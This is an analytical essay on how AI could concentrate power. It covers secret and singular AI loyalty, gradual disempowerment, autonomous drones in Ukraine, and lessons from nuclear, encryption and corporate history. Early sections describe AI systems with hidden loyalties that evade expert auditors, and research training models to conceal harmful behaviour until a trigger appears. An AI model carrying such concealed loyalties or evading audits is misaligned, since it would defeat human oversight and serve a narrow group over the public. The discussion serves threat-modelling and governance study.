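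AI could help one person or a small group gain power in three ways. The first is singular loyalty, where an AI system is openly built to obey that person or group above the law and the institution. For example, a president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow presidential orders, and the engineers might never settle what the robots should do when an order is illegal. The second is secret loyalty, where the system has a hidden disposition to serve that person or group. The third is exclusive access, where a few people have much more capable AI than everyone else and use it for strategy, weapons research or hacking.

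| | Who is best placed | What the AI must be able to do | What else has to happen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular loyalty | Heads of state, commanders, company chiefs | Replace soldiers or officials | Institutions deploy it and accept that it obeys one person |
| Secret loyalty | Chiefs of leading AI companies | Hide its loyalty from expert auditors | Governments or armies deploy it without noticing |
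| Exclusive access | A few executives or senior officials | Outperform top human experts in fields useful for seizing power | Rivals and overseers have nothing comparable |

Forethought says that all three depend on AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. It assumes systems that surpass the best human experts, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. It estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run between one and ten billion copies of such a system, each working about five times as many hours as a person. The estimate assumes that each copy would need no more computation than a human brain, and nobody knows whether that will be true. Forethought also cites a rough calculation that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run, and that mass production might bring this below $1.

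Other parts of the analysis have firmer support. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so even a partly automated army could create the danger. Researchers have also trained models to hide a harmful behaviour until a particular signal appears, although Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar judged this deception basic and easy to discover. They expected secret loyalties to become easier to insert once AI does most AI development, because fewer employees would be present to notice. Detection methods may also improve, and the three do not claim to know whether insertion or detection will improve faster.

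Their account of a slower route is the easiest to believe because it needs no robots. An elected leader can remove the checks on an office one at a time, which political scientists call "backsliding". Governments hold many legal powers that they rarely use in full because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a tax authority could audit every donor to the opposition, and an election office could use software in place of reluctant employees. AI models can already read documents and apply rules to them. The leader would still need judges to go along and police officers to carry out the decisions, but could do without many of the clerks who might have leaked the plan.

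The report's scenarios of presidents and executives seizing power are invented. They show that such a takeover is conceivable but don't establish that it is likely. The risk also depends heavily on safeguards, such as buying military AI from several suppliers, which could block some routes to power altogether.

### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose power without anyone wanting to seize it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish people's explicit influence over the state, such as voting, from the implicit influence they have because the state relies on their work. They think the implicit influence may matter more, and that it is hard to notice because every society has had it.

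Suppose a welfare ministry replaces its caseworkers with software because it is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. The caseworkers sometimes bent a harsh rule, warned their managers that it was hurting people or complained to a newspaper. The software applies the rule to everyone from the first day. Other ministries follow to save money, and the army follows because a rival country has. Each decision is defensible, and voters may approve of all of them. Kulveit and colleagues expect such a state might well have less crime, less petty corruption and better services. People would still vote, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones, and protests would worry them less.

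In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but have little influence over what the state does. In the extreme outcome, absolute disempowerment, the state no longer protects even their basic needs. The paper's argument for absolute disempowerment requires many more assumptions, including that AI replaces people in almost every kind of work and that governments fail to redistribute the proceeds.

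While they still have a vote, voters could tax AI companies, require human officials for certain decisions or slow the whole process down. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the pressures reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying and persuasion, and a country that holds back may fall behind one that doesn't. The difficulty is real, but they don't measure how strong the pressures are, and democracies have restrained profitable industries before. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios also assume technological progress in AI will continue without interruption.

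A coup has a culprit, and investigators could in principle find a hidden loyalty or an illegal order. Gradual disempowerment would instead show up in statistics, such as a fall in labour's share of national income, in the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, or in the number of officials with the authority to say no. An audit showing that every government model fully complies with the law would be good evidence against the danger of a coup, but almost no evidence against gradual disempowerment.

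### Autonomous weapons in late 2026

Soldiers are probably the hardest people for a ruler to replace, and the war in Ukraine is the best evidence of how far armies have got in replacing them. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the American think tank CSIS, reports that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports a higher figure from Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister. But people control most of these drones remotely, and a drone strike can require more people than a rifle shot. CSIS counts three to six people for one small drone hitting one target: a pilot for each drone involved, someone watching the sensors, an engineer preparing the explosive and a commander who decides on the attack.

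Software increasingly flies the last part of a drone's mission. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis, a drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot flew towards a car, selected it on the screen and let go of the controls, and a small onboard computer steered the rest of the way. The system can steer for the last 500 metres. It is meant to defeat jamming by letting the drone keep going after the enemy cuts its radio link. The company says its guidance module costs from $150 and makes a hit two to five times as likely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* cites a report by Ukraine's defence ministry that AI-guided strikes increased tenfold during 2026. In these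 strikes a person still chooses what to hit.

On July 6, 2026, Russian operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The drones had no antennas for receiving further orders. According to Hindustan Times, citing a New York Times investigation, one of them probably aimed at propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. It missed and hit an apartment building, killing three people. Investigators could work this out because the drone's computer, a $249 Nvidia module, was unencrypted. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

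Ukraine may have used fully autonomous drones to kill soldiers in mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports a drone developer's claim that a swarm of ten drones cut its own communications near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the claim, and its official position is that it fields no such weapons.

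Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that by the autumn of 2026 Ukrainian forces were detecting dozens of Russian drones of the same type every day around Zaporizhzhia (UA.News, *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*). In December, the analyst Rob Lee said that Russia was also using AI-equipped drones against Kyiv, but that their target recognition still made many errors (UNN, *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, 2026).

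So autonomous weapons are in regular use, but their abilities are narrow. The Zaporizhzhia drone could recognise a type of object in a place that people had picked. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a machine that receives a goal and works out the route, the target and the method of attack by itself. CSIS also writes in the same paper that Russia is fielding "fully autonomous systems". The two statements are compatible if the second refers only to choosing and striking a target.

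The number of people behind each weapon matters more to citizens' power than who picks the target. Two hundred drone strikes carried out the way CSIS describes would take 600 to 1,200 people. Hindustan Times reports that in January 2026 Chinese state television showed a single soldier controlling more than 200 drones. The demonstration involved no enemy, which leaves out most of the difficulty, and somebody had to prepare and launch the drones, but it indicates what armies are aiming for. Drones can already replace infantry in some attacks. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports one such attack, in a war where people still make the decisions to strike. It also cites a finding that soldiers learn to use autonomous systems in half an hour to a day. Pilots who can be replaced that quickly have much less bargaining power than pilots who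 take months to train.

### Who would still have to cooperate

An automated army would still need many people. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and workers must build, repair, transport and arm them. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert doubts that operators will disappear even in the medium term, partly because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone might go wrong and threaten its own side. A ruler would have the same reason to keep people in charge of machines that patrol the capital.

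These workers are less able to refuse than soldiers are. A soldier facing a crowd knows what the order means and can disobey it on the spot. A worker who solders circuit boards doesn't know whether someone will use them months later against a foreign army or a demonstration, and a strike at that point comes too late to affect the drones already in the warehouse. Some suppliers don't know they are taking part. The Zaporizhzhia drone contained a module that Nvidia doesn't sell in Russia, but Russia can get it through resale markets. Only a small number of commanders, technicians and software engineers could stop an automated force on the day it was used, and a ruler can watch or reward them far more easily than an army.

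Cheap drones could also strengthen citizens against their rulers. A $3,000 drone can disable a tank, as Craycraft notes, and guidance that only great powers once had now costs a few hundred dollars. Rebels and small countries have already benefited. But being able to destroy a tank doesn't give citizens a peaceful way to make a government listen. Ukraine's success with drones depends on a state, an industry and foreign money, which an unarmed opposition party doesn't have. A small group of plotters could also get these weapons, so the weapons may make governments less secure without making them more accountable.

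The weapons used in Ukraine are also poorly suited to governing. They find vehicles, fuel tanks and soldiers in a war zone and blow them up. To put down a strike, a government has to identify the organisers, arrest them without killing bystanders, hold them and get the trains running again. None of these weapons comes close to doing this, so a ruler in 2026 who wants to rule by force still has to persuade police officers and soldiers to carry out orders. Office work is easier to automate. Chinese police departments that bought facial recognition later hired fewer officers, and language models can already do part of the work of officials who check tax returns, approve permits or draw up lists of suspects. If citizens lose leverage in the next few years, they will probably lose it because governments need fewer officials, well before governments need fewer soldiers.

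## Does the comparison with nuclear technology hold?

Many people looking for a way to control AI turn first to nuclear history. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating AI (Röhrlich, *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*). The IAEA's inspectors check civilian nuclear sites. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover four topics: how people first tried to control a powerful new technology in the 1940s, how rival powers manage their competition, how international agencies and treaties work, and how domestic regulators keep dangerous industries safe.

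AI and nuclear technology both have civilian and military uses, both could do enormous harm, and great powers have raced each other to develop both. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that the bomb's early years were also a rare moment when influential people in the United States, then the only country that had it, seriously considered giving it up.

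### The plans of 1946

In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson. The committee asked five consultants how the world could prevent atomic war and still benefit from atomic energy. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues published their answer that March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

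The consultants first considered and rejected the obvious scheme, in which nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. Much of the work is the same for peaceful and military purposes, so inspectors would have to judge what a country meant to do with its uranium. A single uranium separation plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments, and the consultants doubted that able scientists would want such a dreary job. A nation that suspected its neighbour of cheating would also have a strong reason to cheat.

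The consultants proposed that an international authority own every uranium mine and every plant that could make material for bombs. If anyone else opened a mine, that alone would become a violation and a warning sign, whatever they said the uranium was for. The plan relied on the fact that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. The authority would also do its own research, because inspectors who didn't know the latest methods might not recognise a new kind of plant. Countries could carry on safer activities themselves, such as research with small reactors.

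President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations. Baruch toughened the plan before presenting it in June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a very different one. Zaidi and Dafoe's account shows where the original American plan, Baruch's version and the Soviet plan differed most.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
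| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mines and dangerous plants | The international authority owns and runs them | The authority runs the dangerous plants, and private firms do the mining and refining | No international ownership |
| American bombs | The United States hands them over in stages | The United States gives up little until late in the process | All countries destroy their bombs within three months |
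| Punishment for violations | Left open | "Immediate, swift, and sure", with no veto | Each country's own laws, with the Security Council veto kept |

The consultants had left out punishment because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to a history on the US Energy Department's OSTI website.

Baruch and Gromyko each wanted the other side to give up its protection first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its resources while the United States still had its bombs, and the Americans could then have withdrawn. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs with little assurance that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

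The Soviet Union was already building a bomb. Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, and Gromyko later said that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the American government had also lost hope and was negotiating only for propaganda. In December the UN's atomic commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Baruch's changes made the plan harder to accept, but Stalin would probably have refused it without them too.

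### A government monopoly at home

While the talks were failing, the US government took almost complete control of nuclear technology at home. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up a civilian commission of five members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission owned all fissionable material in the country, including any that a private laboratory had lawfully made, and nearly all the plants that could produce it. Companies could run these plants under contract, subject to frequent inspection. Congress revoked patents on inventions useful only for nuclear weapons or for producing fissionable material, and promised compensation. Before the commission could license a civilian use, Congress had to receive a report on the likely social, political and economic effects of that use and then had 90 days to act.

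The law also created a category of secrets called "restricted data", which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the commission released it. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The commission could not share even industrial information with other countries until Congress declared that international safeguards were working. That ban applied to Britain too, although British scientists had helped to build the bomb.

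Congress loosened the government's nuclear monopoly in 1954 and opened nuclear power to private companies. The encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Acts* connects the change to the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953, after which the United States had less use for extreme secrecy and needed allies more.

### Two classes of state

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a new international agency through which countries would share civilian nuclear technology. Röhrlich finds mixed motives behind the speech. Eisenhower wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but also to make the technology legitimate despite its risks, draw the public's attention away from its military side and shape the new world order.

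The IAEA, which began work in 1957, had no monopoly on mines or dangerous plants. Governments kept their own and promised to use them peacefully, and inspectors checked whether they did. Barnard and colleagues had thought this arrangement hopeless.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967, could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspections, in return for access to civilian technology. According to one explanation Hatz reports, the treaty succeeded where Baruch had failed because each superpower could by then destroy the other, and both gained from keeping further countries out. Critics object that such an arrangement entrenches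 inequality between countries. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal and built a bomb. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so the inspections that the consultants dismissed have worked better than expected, at least alongside alliances, export controls and threats.

### Uranium, chips and copies

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, describes the nuclear non-proliferation system as a cartel of exporters. A cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Enriched uranium and plutonium meet this condition, but Horowitz and Kahn argue that nothing in AI does. Advanced chips come closest, since TSMC dominates their production. However, smugglers have reportedly taken many to China, Chinese companies may learn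 to make their own, and better algorithms can get more out of fewer chips.

This shows that chip controls leak, but Horowitz and Kahn accept that they still buy time. An article in War on the Rocks adds that a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is an industrial installation that needs power, networking and cooling, which should make it easier for inspectors to monitor. But the same cluster may run research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so inspectors who find it may not know what it is used for. The consultants of 1946 avoided that difficulty by proposing that only the authority be allowed to mine uranium. Governments can hardly ban everyone from running data centres, though they might single out the largest training runs.

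The comparison fails for a finished model. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, whereas a kilogram of uranium cannot be in two bombs at once. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights also skips its training altogether, which is a far larger gain than a country would have made from learning American nuclear information. In 1946 Acheson's committee estimated that if the United States revealed the information needed to discuss the committee's plan, a country able to build a bomb in five years might save up to one year. That country would still have had to build the factories.

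### How clear was the nuclear line?

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, see "hard lines" between peaceful and military nuclear technology. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel, and they say neither process has a peaceful purpose. No such step separates an AI model that helps scientists design medicines from one that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent.

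The comparison is right about AI but exaggerates how clear the line is between civilian and military uses of nuclear technology. Some countries extract plutonium to make civilian fuel, and some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium. Enrichment is also a matter of degree. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms to reach 4%, and only about 167 more to reach 90%. A country that makes reactor fuel has therefore already done most of the work for a bomb, and can use the same kind of machines for the rest.

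Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, observes that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay. In Röhrlich's view, people have to negotiate such lines because the technology doesn't supply them. The line in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report needed correcting almost at once. The report expressed the hope that countries could safely run reactors on material "denatured" with added isotopes that made it unsuitable for bombs. Less than two weeks after publication, 12 Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, issued a correction through the Department of State (*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946), explaining that denaturing could not provide safety by itself and in some cases would only make a weapon less effective. Zaidi and Dafoe go further and write that such denaturing is not technically possible. The report had at least warned that the line between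 safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed".

Nuclear negotiators could argue about how far uranium is enriched, a percentage that instruments can measure. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the amount of compute used to train a model. It gives some indication of the model's capability, but it can't show whether the owner uses the model to diagnose patients or to search their messages.

### Who owned it, and who feared it

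Governments paid for and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades. In 2023, by contrast, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero.

Companies took part in the nuclear project. Three of the five consultants were executives of private firms, and contractors operated government plants. But under the 1946 law, a contractor did not own the plant or the material and could not patent a weapon. It could turn down the work, but it had no bomb to sell and so could not set conditions of sale on how the army used one. Anthropic could try to set such conditions because it owned Claude.

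Critics of the comparison also say that Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone what nuclear weapons do, and that no disaster has done the same for AI. Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that this shock persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of the weapons. Several people involved in the early years believed that nobody could stop the spread, and setting up the IAEA took more than a decade. The 1946 talks began ten months after the bombings and still failed, which shows that governments can agree that a technology is terrible and still disagree about who should have it.

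### Can a poor comparison still be useful?

Horowitz and Kahn raise two further objections. The first is that AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy and nuclear technology's most important geopolitical use is the bomb. The second is that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI increases gradually with its performance, so there is no obvious threshold that a treaty could stop countries from crossing. They accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might create one. They would rather build on bodies that already set standards for particular fields, such as aviation and medicines.

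Klyman and Piliero prefer rules about conduct. Their example is a US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which limited how warships behaved near each other but not which ships either navy could build. They also note that the United States shared with the Soviet Union electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and suggest that rivals could share safety technology for AI.

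Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful where it fails. Researchers who asked whether IAEA-style inspection would work on software concluded that it probably wouldn't, and some turned to monitoring chips instead. Nuclear history also provides a vocabulary for thinking about deterrence, and the plans of 1946 make equally ambitious proposals for AI easier to take seriously. This is a good defence of careful comparison, but it doesn't show how often the analogy misleads people. Hatz included only works that engaged with nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, whereas a politician who calls for "an IAEA for AI" in a speech may never consider the differences.

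### Weapons that cannot govern

The domestic part of Hatz's review covers accidents, audits and liability, but none of the review's four problems is how to protect citizens from their own government. Yet for the division of power, the two technologies differ most in what they let a government do to its own citizens. A nuclear weapon can destroy a foreign city or deter an invasion, but it is almost useless for governing. A government can't use one to identify who wrote a leaflet or to assess taxes. The Soviet Union's tens of thousands of warheads did not prevent its collapse in 1991.

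The people who designed nuclear controls therefore had little reason to worry about this kind of abuse. Barnard and colleagues listed six requirements for a good plan, which covered matters such as early warning of an attack, rivalry between nations and the peaceful benefits of atomic energy, but not a government's power over its own people. The Non-Proliferation Treaty takes no account of how its members govern, and two of the five states that could keep their weapons were communist dictatorships.

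An AI treaty modelled on nuclear treaties could achieve its aims without protecting citizens from their own governments. A government could admit every inspector, keep every training run below the agreed limit and threaten no neighbour, and still use a permitted model to read the whole population's messages. If the treaty also reserved the strongest models for a few states, it would not make citizens of those states any safer from their own governments.

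### Secrecy and the president's bomb

Nuclear weapons did weaken democratic constraint, though less directly, by giving governments reasons for secrecy and for very fast decisions. Secrecy kept Truman from learning of the Manhattan Project while he was vice-president, although it failed to keep out Soviet spies. He received a full briefing only in late April 1945, less than four months before Hiroshima. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the memorandum he read that day, which treated the bomb's use against Japan as already decided.

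Secrecy also made public debate worse. The 12 scientists who corrected the record on denaturing blamed the misunderstanding partly on security rules that had kept the technical facts from the public. The 1946 law gave Congress real powers over the civilian commission, but legislators who learned secrets while overseeing it could not explain them to voters.

The president's sole power to order a nuclear strike began as an attempt at restraint. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army learned that another bomb would be ready in about a week. Truman ordered that nobody use it without his express authority and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible, according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, published by The President and the Bomb. He distrusted the military's eagerness to use the weapon,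 and for years he left almost all the bombs in the custody of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues that this control helped prevent another nuclear attack while Truman was in office, according to a review by the Society for U.S. Intellectual History.

The National Security Council, a group of the president's senior advisers, made the rule that only the president could order the bomb's use. It wrote the rule into policy in 1948, without an act of Congress. In 1950 the White House claimed that only the president could authorise the bomb's use "by law", but no such law existed. As Wellerstein (2018) explains in *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, that act dealt with who kept the weapons and left open who could order their use. Civilian custody, the one physical check, then disappeared as presidents came to fear a surprise attack. By January 1961 the military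 held about 90% of more than 18,000 weapons.

Today a US president gives the order to a military command centre, which can send it to the launch crews in about a minute. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two crews turning their keys is enough to launch them, even if the other three refuse. Robert Kehler, a former head of US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that if a president unexpectedly demanded a strike, officers at the command centre would ask questions and bring in advisers. The officers must also refuse an illegal order, but Knight-Boyle counters that hardly anyone beyond that centre would be in a position to judge whether the order was legal.

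Officials have twice tried to add their own check on the president's power to launch nuclear weapons. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to bring any launch order to him or to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Around the end of President Trump's first term, General Mark Milley told officers to call him if such an order came. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had clear legal authority to stop the president. Stopping an order would have meant an unelected official secretly overruling an elected one, and nobody else could have stepped in if the attempt failed.

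The usual defence of letting a president alone order a nuclear launch is that incoming missiles might leave less than ten minutes to decide. A government could make the same argument for letting one person control powerful AI. The argument would have some force during a cyberattack, but none when officials are deciding whose messages to search, because a judge has time to review a warrant request.

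## What do railways, encryption, chartered companies and aviation teach?

Nuclear history is a weak guide to a technology that companies build and sell to everyone. Four other histories are more useful on particular points: how armies adopted railways and electricity, how strong encryption reached the public against the US government's wishes, how legislatures and courts dealt with companies that had grown as powerful as states, and how regulators license aircraft and medicines.

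### Railways, electricity and the army

In 1846 Prussia moved 14,500 soldiers to Kraków by rail in two days to put down an uprising, as Zeng (2025) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence's Martial Turn*. When Prussia went to war with France in 1870, it had nine railway lines to the front and France had four. After Prussia won, its rivals built more railways. By 1914 Europe's network had tripled to 180,000 miles, and France had 16 lines to the front against Germany's 13. Railways had helped Prussia win quickly in 1870, but in the First World War both sides had them and used them to keep millions of men supplied in trenches for four years. Prussia's head start lasted about 40 years at most, and it ended because other states copied Prussia, not because any parliament imposed restraint.

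Railways also gave power to the workers who ran them. In October 1905 a strike that began among Moscow railway workers spread across Russia, and within weeks Tsar Nicholas II promised an elected parliament. But in 1910 the French government broke a rail strike by calling the strikers up as soldiers. AI is unlikely to give workers the leverage that railway workers had, because a data centre needs few people to run it.

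Electricity took longer to change armies, and changed them in ways that few people expected. Ding and Dafoe (2021) collect some of the predictions in *Engines of Power*. Magazines predicted destructive electric rays, and the inventor of the Gatling gun imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who helped to electrify the American fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". In practice, armies and navies used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio and firing a ship's guns together. Electricity mattered at least as much in factories. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% in 1919, and this change made it possible to mass-produce weapons.

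All this took decades. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but needed about 15 years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers didn't want people on land giving orders to their ships.

Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology most helps armies that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Their main example is Russia, whose army sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical company and imported parts such as high-voltage transformers. When the First World War cut off these imports, Russian factories couldn't replace them. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans listened to its unencrypted radio orders and captured about 100,000 men.

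To check whether Russia was behind in everything, Ding and Dafoe also looked at submarines, which require a small group of specialists rather than a whole industry. Russia had 18 before the war, and the best of them matched foreign designs. This supports the theory but doesn't prove it, since a few submarine crews are much easier to train and equip than an army of millions, whatever the technology.

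*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* raises the opposite possibility, that AI will spread quickly between armies because companies develop it for ordinary customers. Both views can be right, because the speed at which a technology spreads depends partly on whether other countries have the industry to copy it. France had the industry to copy Prussia's railways, but Russia lacked the industry to copy Britain's radios. A country can also fall behind in using its own invention. The same essay notes that Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but planned to use its planes as spotters for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies used carriers as floating airfields.

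Electricity's timetable has been a poor guide to how quickly armed forces take up AI. Ding and Dafoe estimated in 2021 that if AI followed electricity's path, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. By 2026 US agencies were using Claude to plan operations, and the Pentagon reported moving most of its AI work to other suppliers about three months after it broke with Anthropic. No army could have replaced its telephones that fast. AI can spread quickly because it runs on computers and networks that armies already have, although officers may resist reorganising around it, as captains resisted radio.

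A government can't get the full benefit of AI by seizing one laboratory, because it also needs engineers, suppliers and businesses that know how to use the technology. That need gives the civilian economy some influence over the state. But electricity is a poor guide to what an AI supplier can demand, because the supplier can train AI to refuse certain jobs and AI can itself read people's letters.

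### How encryption reached the public

Soldiers, banks and criminals all want to encrypt their messages, so encryption is dual-use in both senses. Until the 1970s the US government had almost all the strong encryption in the country. In 1976 the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published an encryption method that uses a pair of keys. Anyone can scramble a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key can unscramble it. Strangers can therefore write to each other secretly without first meeting to agree on a key.

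This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how the agency tried and failed to stop public funding of such research. In 1979 the NSA began talking openly with universities instead, and the two sides agreed on a limited security review of new work. That agreement broke down as banks, shops and hospitals came to need encryption too.

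In April 1993 the White House proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, tell the story from the opponents' side, since they worked for a group that campaigned against government access to encrypted messages. The chip would have given telephones stronger encryption than most products on sale. But the government would have kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, which would have released both halves to investigators with legal authority to listen. Of 320 public comments on the plan, two were favourable.

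In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found a way to make encrypted calls that the government couldn't unlock. Each call carried a block of data that investigators needed to find the right key, and the receiving chip ran a short check to make sure the block was there. About one random block in 65,536 would pass that check. A caller's computer could try random blocks until one passed, and the call would still be strongly encrypted.

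Officials kept proposing versions in which private companies held the keys, and offered looser export rules in return. The United States treated encryption software as a munition, and in 1994 it usually refused to let companies export products with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a computer testing a billion a second would try them all in 18 minutes. Each additional bit doubles the work, so the same computer would need about 10 billion trillion years for a 128-bit key.

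The export rules on encryption became hard to defend. The State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a printed book containing encryption code, but not a disk containing the same code. Foreign companies were already selling strong encryption, and a 1998 study predicted that the controls would cost the US economy $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. In September 1999, 23 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper, the White House dropped nearly all restrictions on retail products.

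Kehl and colleagues credit a broad alliance of activists, technical experts, companies and politicians of both parties. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the decisive factor was the industry's warning that government access to keys would hold back American technology companies abroad. The two explanations are hard to separate, since the companies were losing money because their customers wanted privacy. But if the industry's warning was decisive, citizens won largely because powerful companies wanted the same thing.

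The government kept other means of surveillance. A 1994 law required telephone companies to keep their networks open to lawful wiretaps, and agencies later learned much from location data and other records that encryption doesn't hide. The export controls also did lasting damage. Vermeer reports that weak "export-grade" encryption stayed in common standards and was still causing security problems in 2023, while the foreign users who most worried the NSA could get strong encryption anyway.

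Vermeer concludes from this history that governments should be wary of any policy that depends heavily on controlling software or model weights. The warning applies best to open-weight models and is less convincing for frontier models whose makers keep the weights private. Karn's encryption code fitted in a book and ran on an ordinary computer, but a frontier model needs a large installation of expensive chips, so the government has a small number of companies it can pressure. In June 2026, the government's export restrictions led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer, a far more complete result than the encryption controls achieved.

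Encryption also protects citizens and ministries equally well, whereas the same AI model is usually more useful to a ministry than to a citizen. And AI companies have less reason to side with citizens than software companies had in the 1990s, because the government now wants to buy their product.

### When companies held the powers of a state

Amodei warns that companies have sometimes captured the state or come to resemble one. He cites the East India Company and the Gilded Age, the period of rapid industrial growth in the United States in the late nineteenth century.

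The East India Company began in 1600 with a royal charter that gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. In 1765, after its army had defeated the rulers of Bengal and their allies, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there. By the early nineteenth century the company, which answered to its shareholders, had an army of around 200,000 soldiers. The British government had reasons to leave it alone. From 1767 the company paid the Treasury £400,000 a year, and some of the men it had made rich bought seats in Parliament.

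Parliament got its chance in 1772, when the company ran out of money and its directors asked for a loan. The following year Parliament lent them £1.4 million on conditions. The company had to show ministers its correspondence about taxes, war and government in India, and a new royal court began work in Calcutta. In 1784 Parliament set up a board of ministers that could overrule the company's political orders. Parliament could also demand more whenever the company's charter came up for renewal, every 20 years. It ended most of the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading altogether in 1833. Eighty-five years after the loan, in 1858, the Crown took over the government of India after a huge rebellion.

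When Parliament transferred the East India Company's powers to the Crown, it gave the people of India no vote on how the Crown used them. An elected government can take control of a dangerous company without giving any control to the people the company had power over. Likewise, a government that took over an AI company would gain its models without becoming any more accountable to the people it used them on, especially if they lived abroad.

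The large American companies never ruled a territory, but they took over some public functions. From the 1860s to the 1930s, Pennsylvania let railway, coal and iron companies employ private police with public powers of arrest. In 1907, when the United States had no central bank, the banker J. P. Morgan led the rescue of the financial system. Congress created the Federal Reserve six years later, partly so that the country wouldn't depend on one man again.

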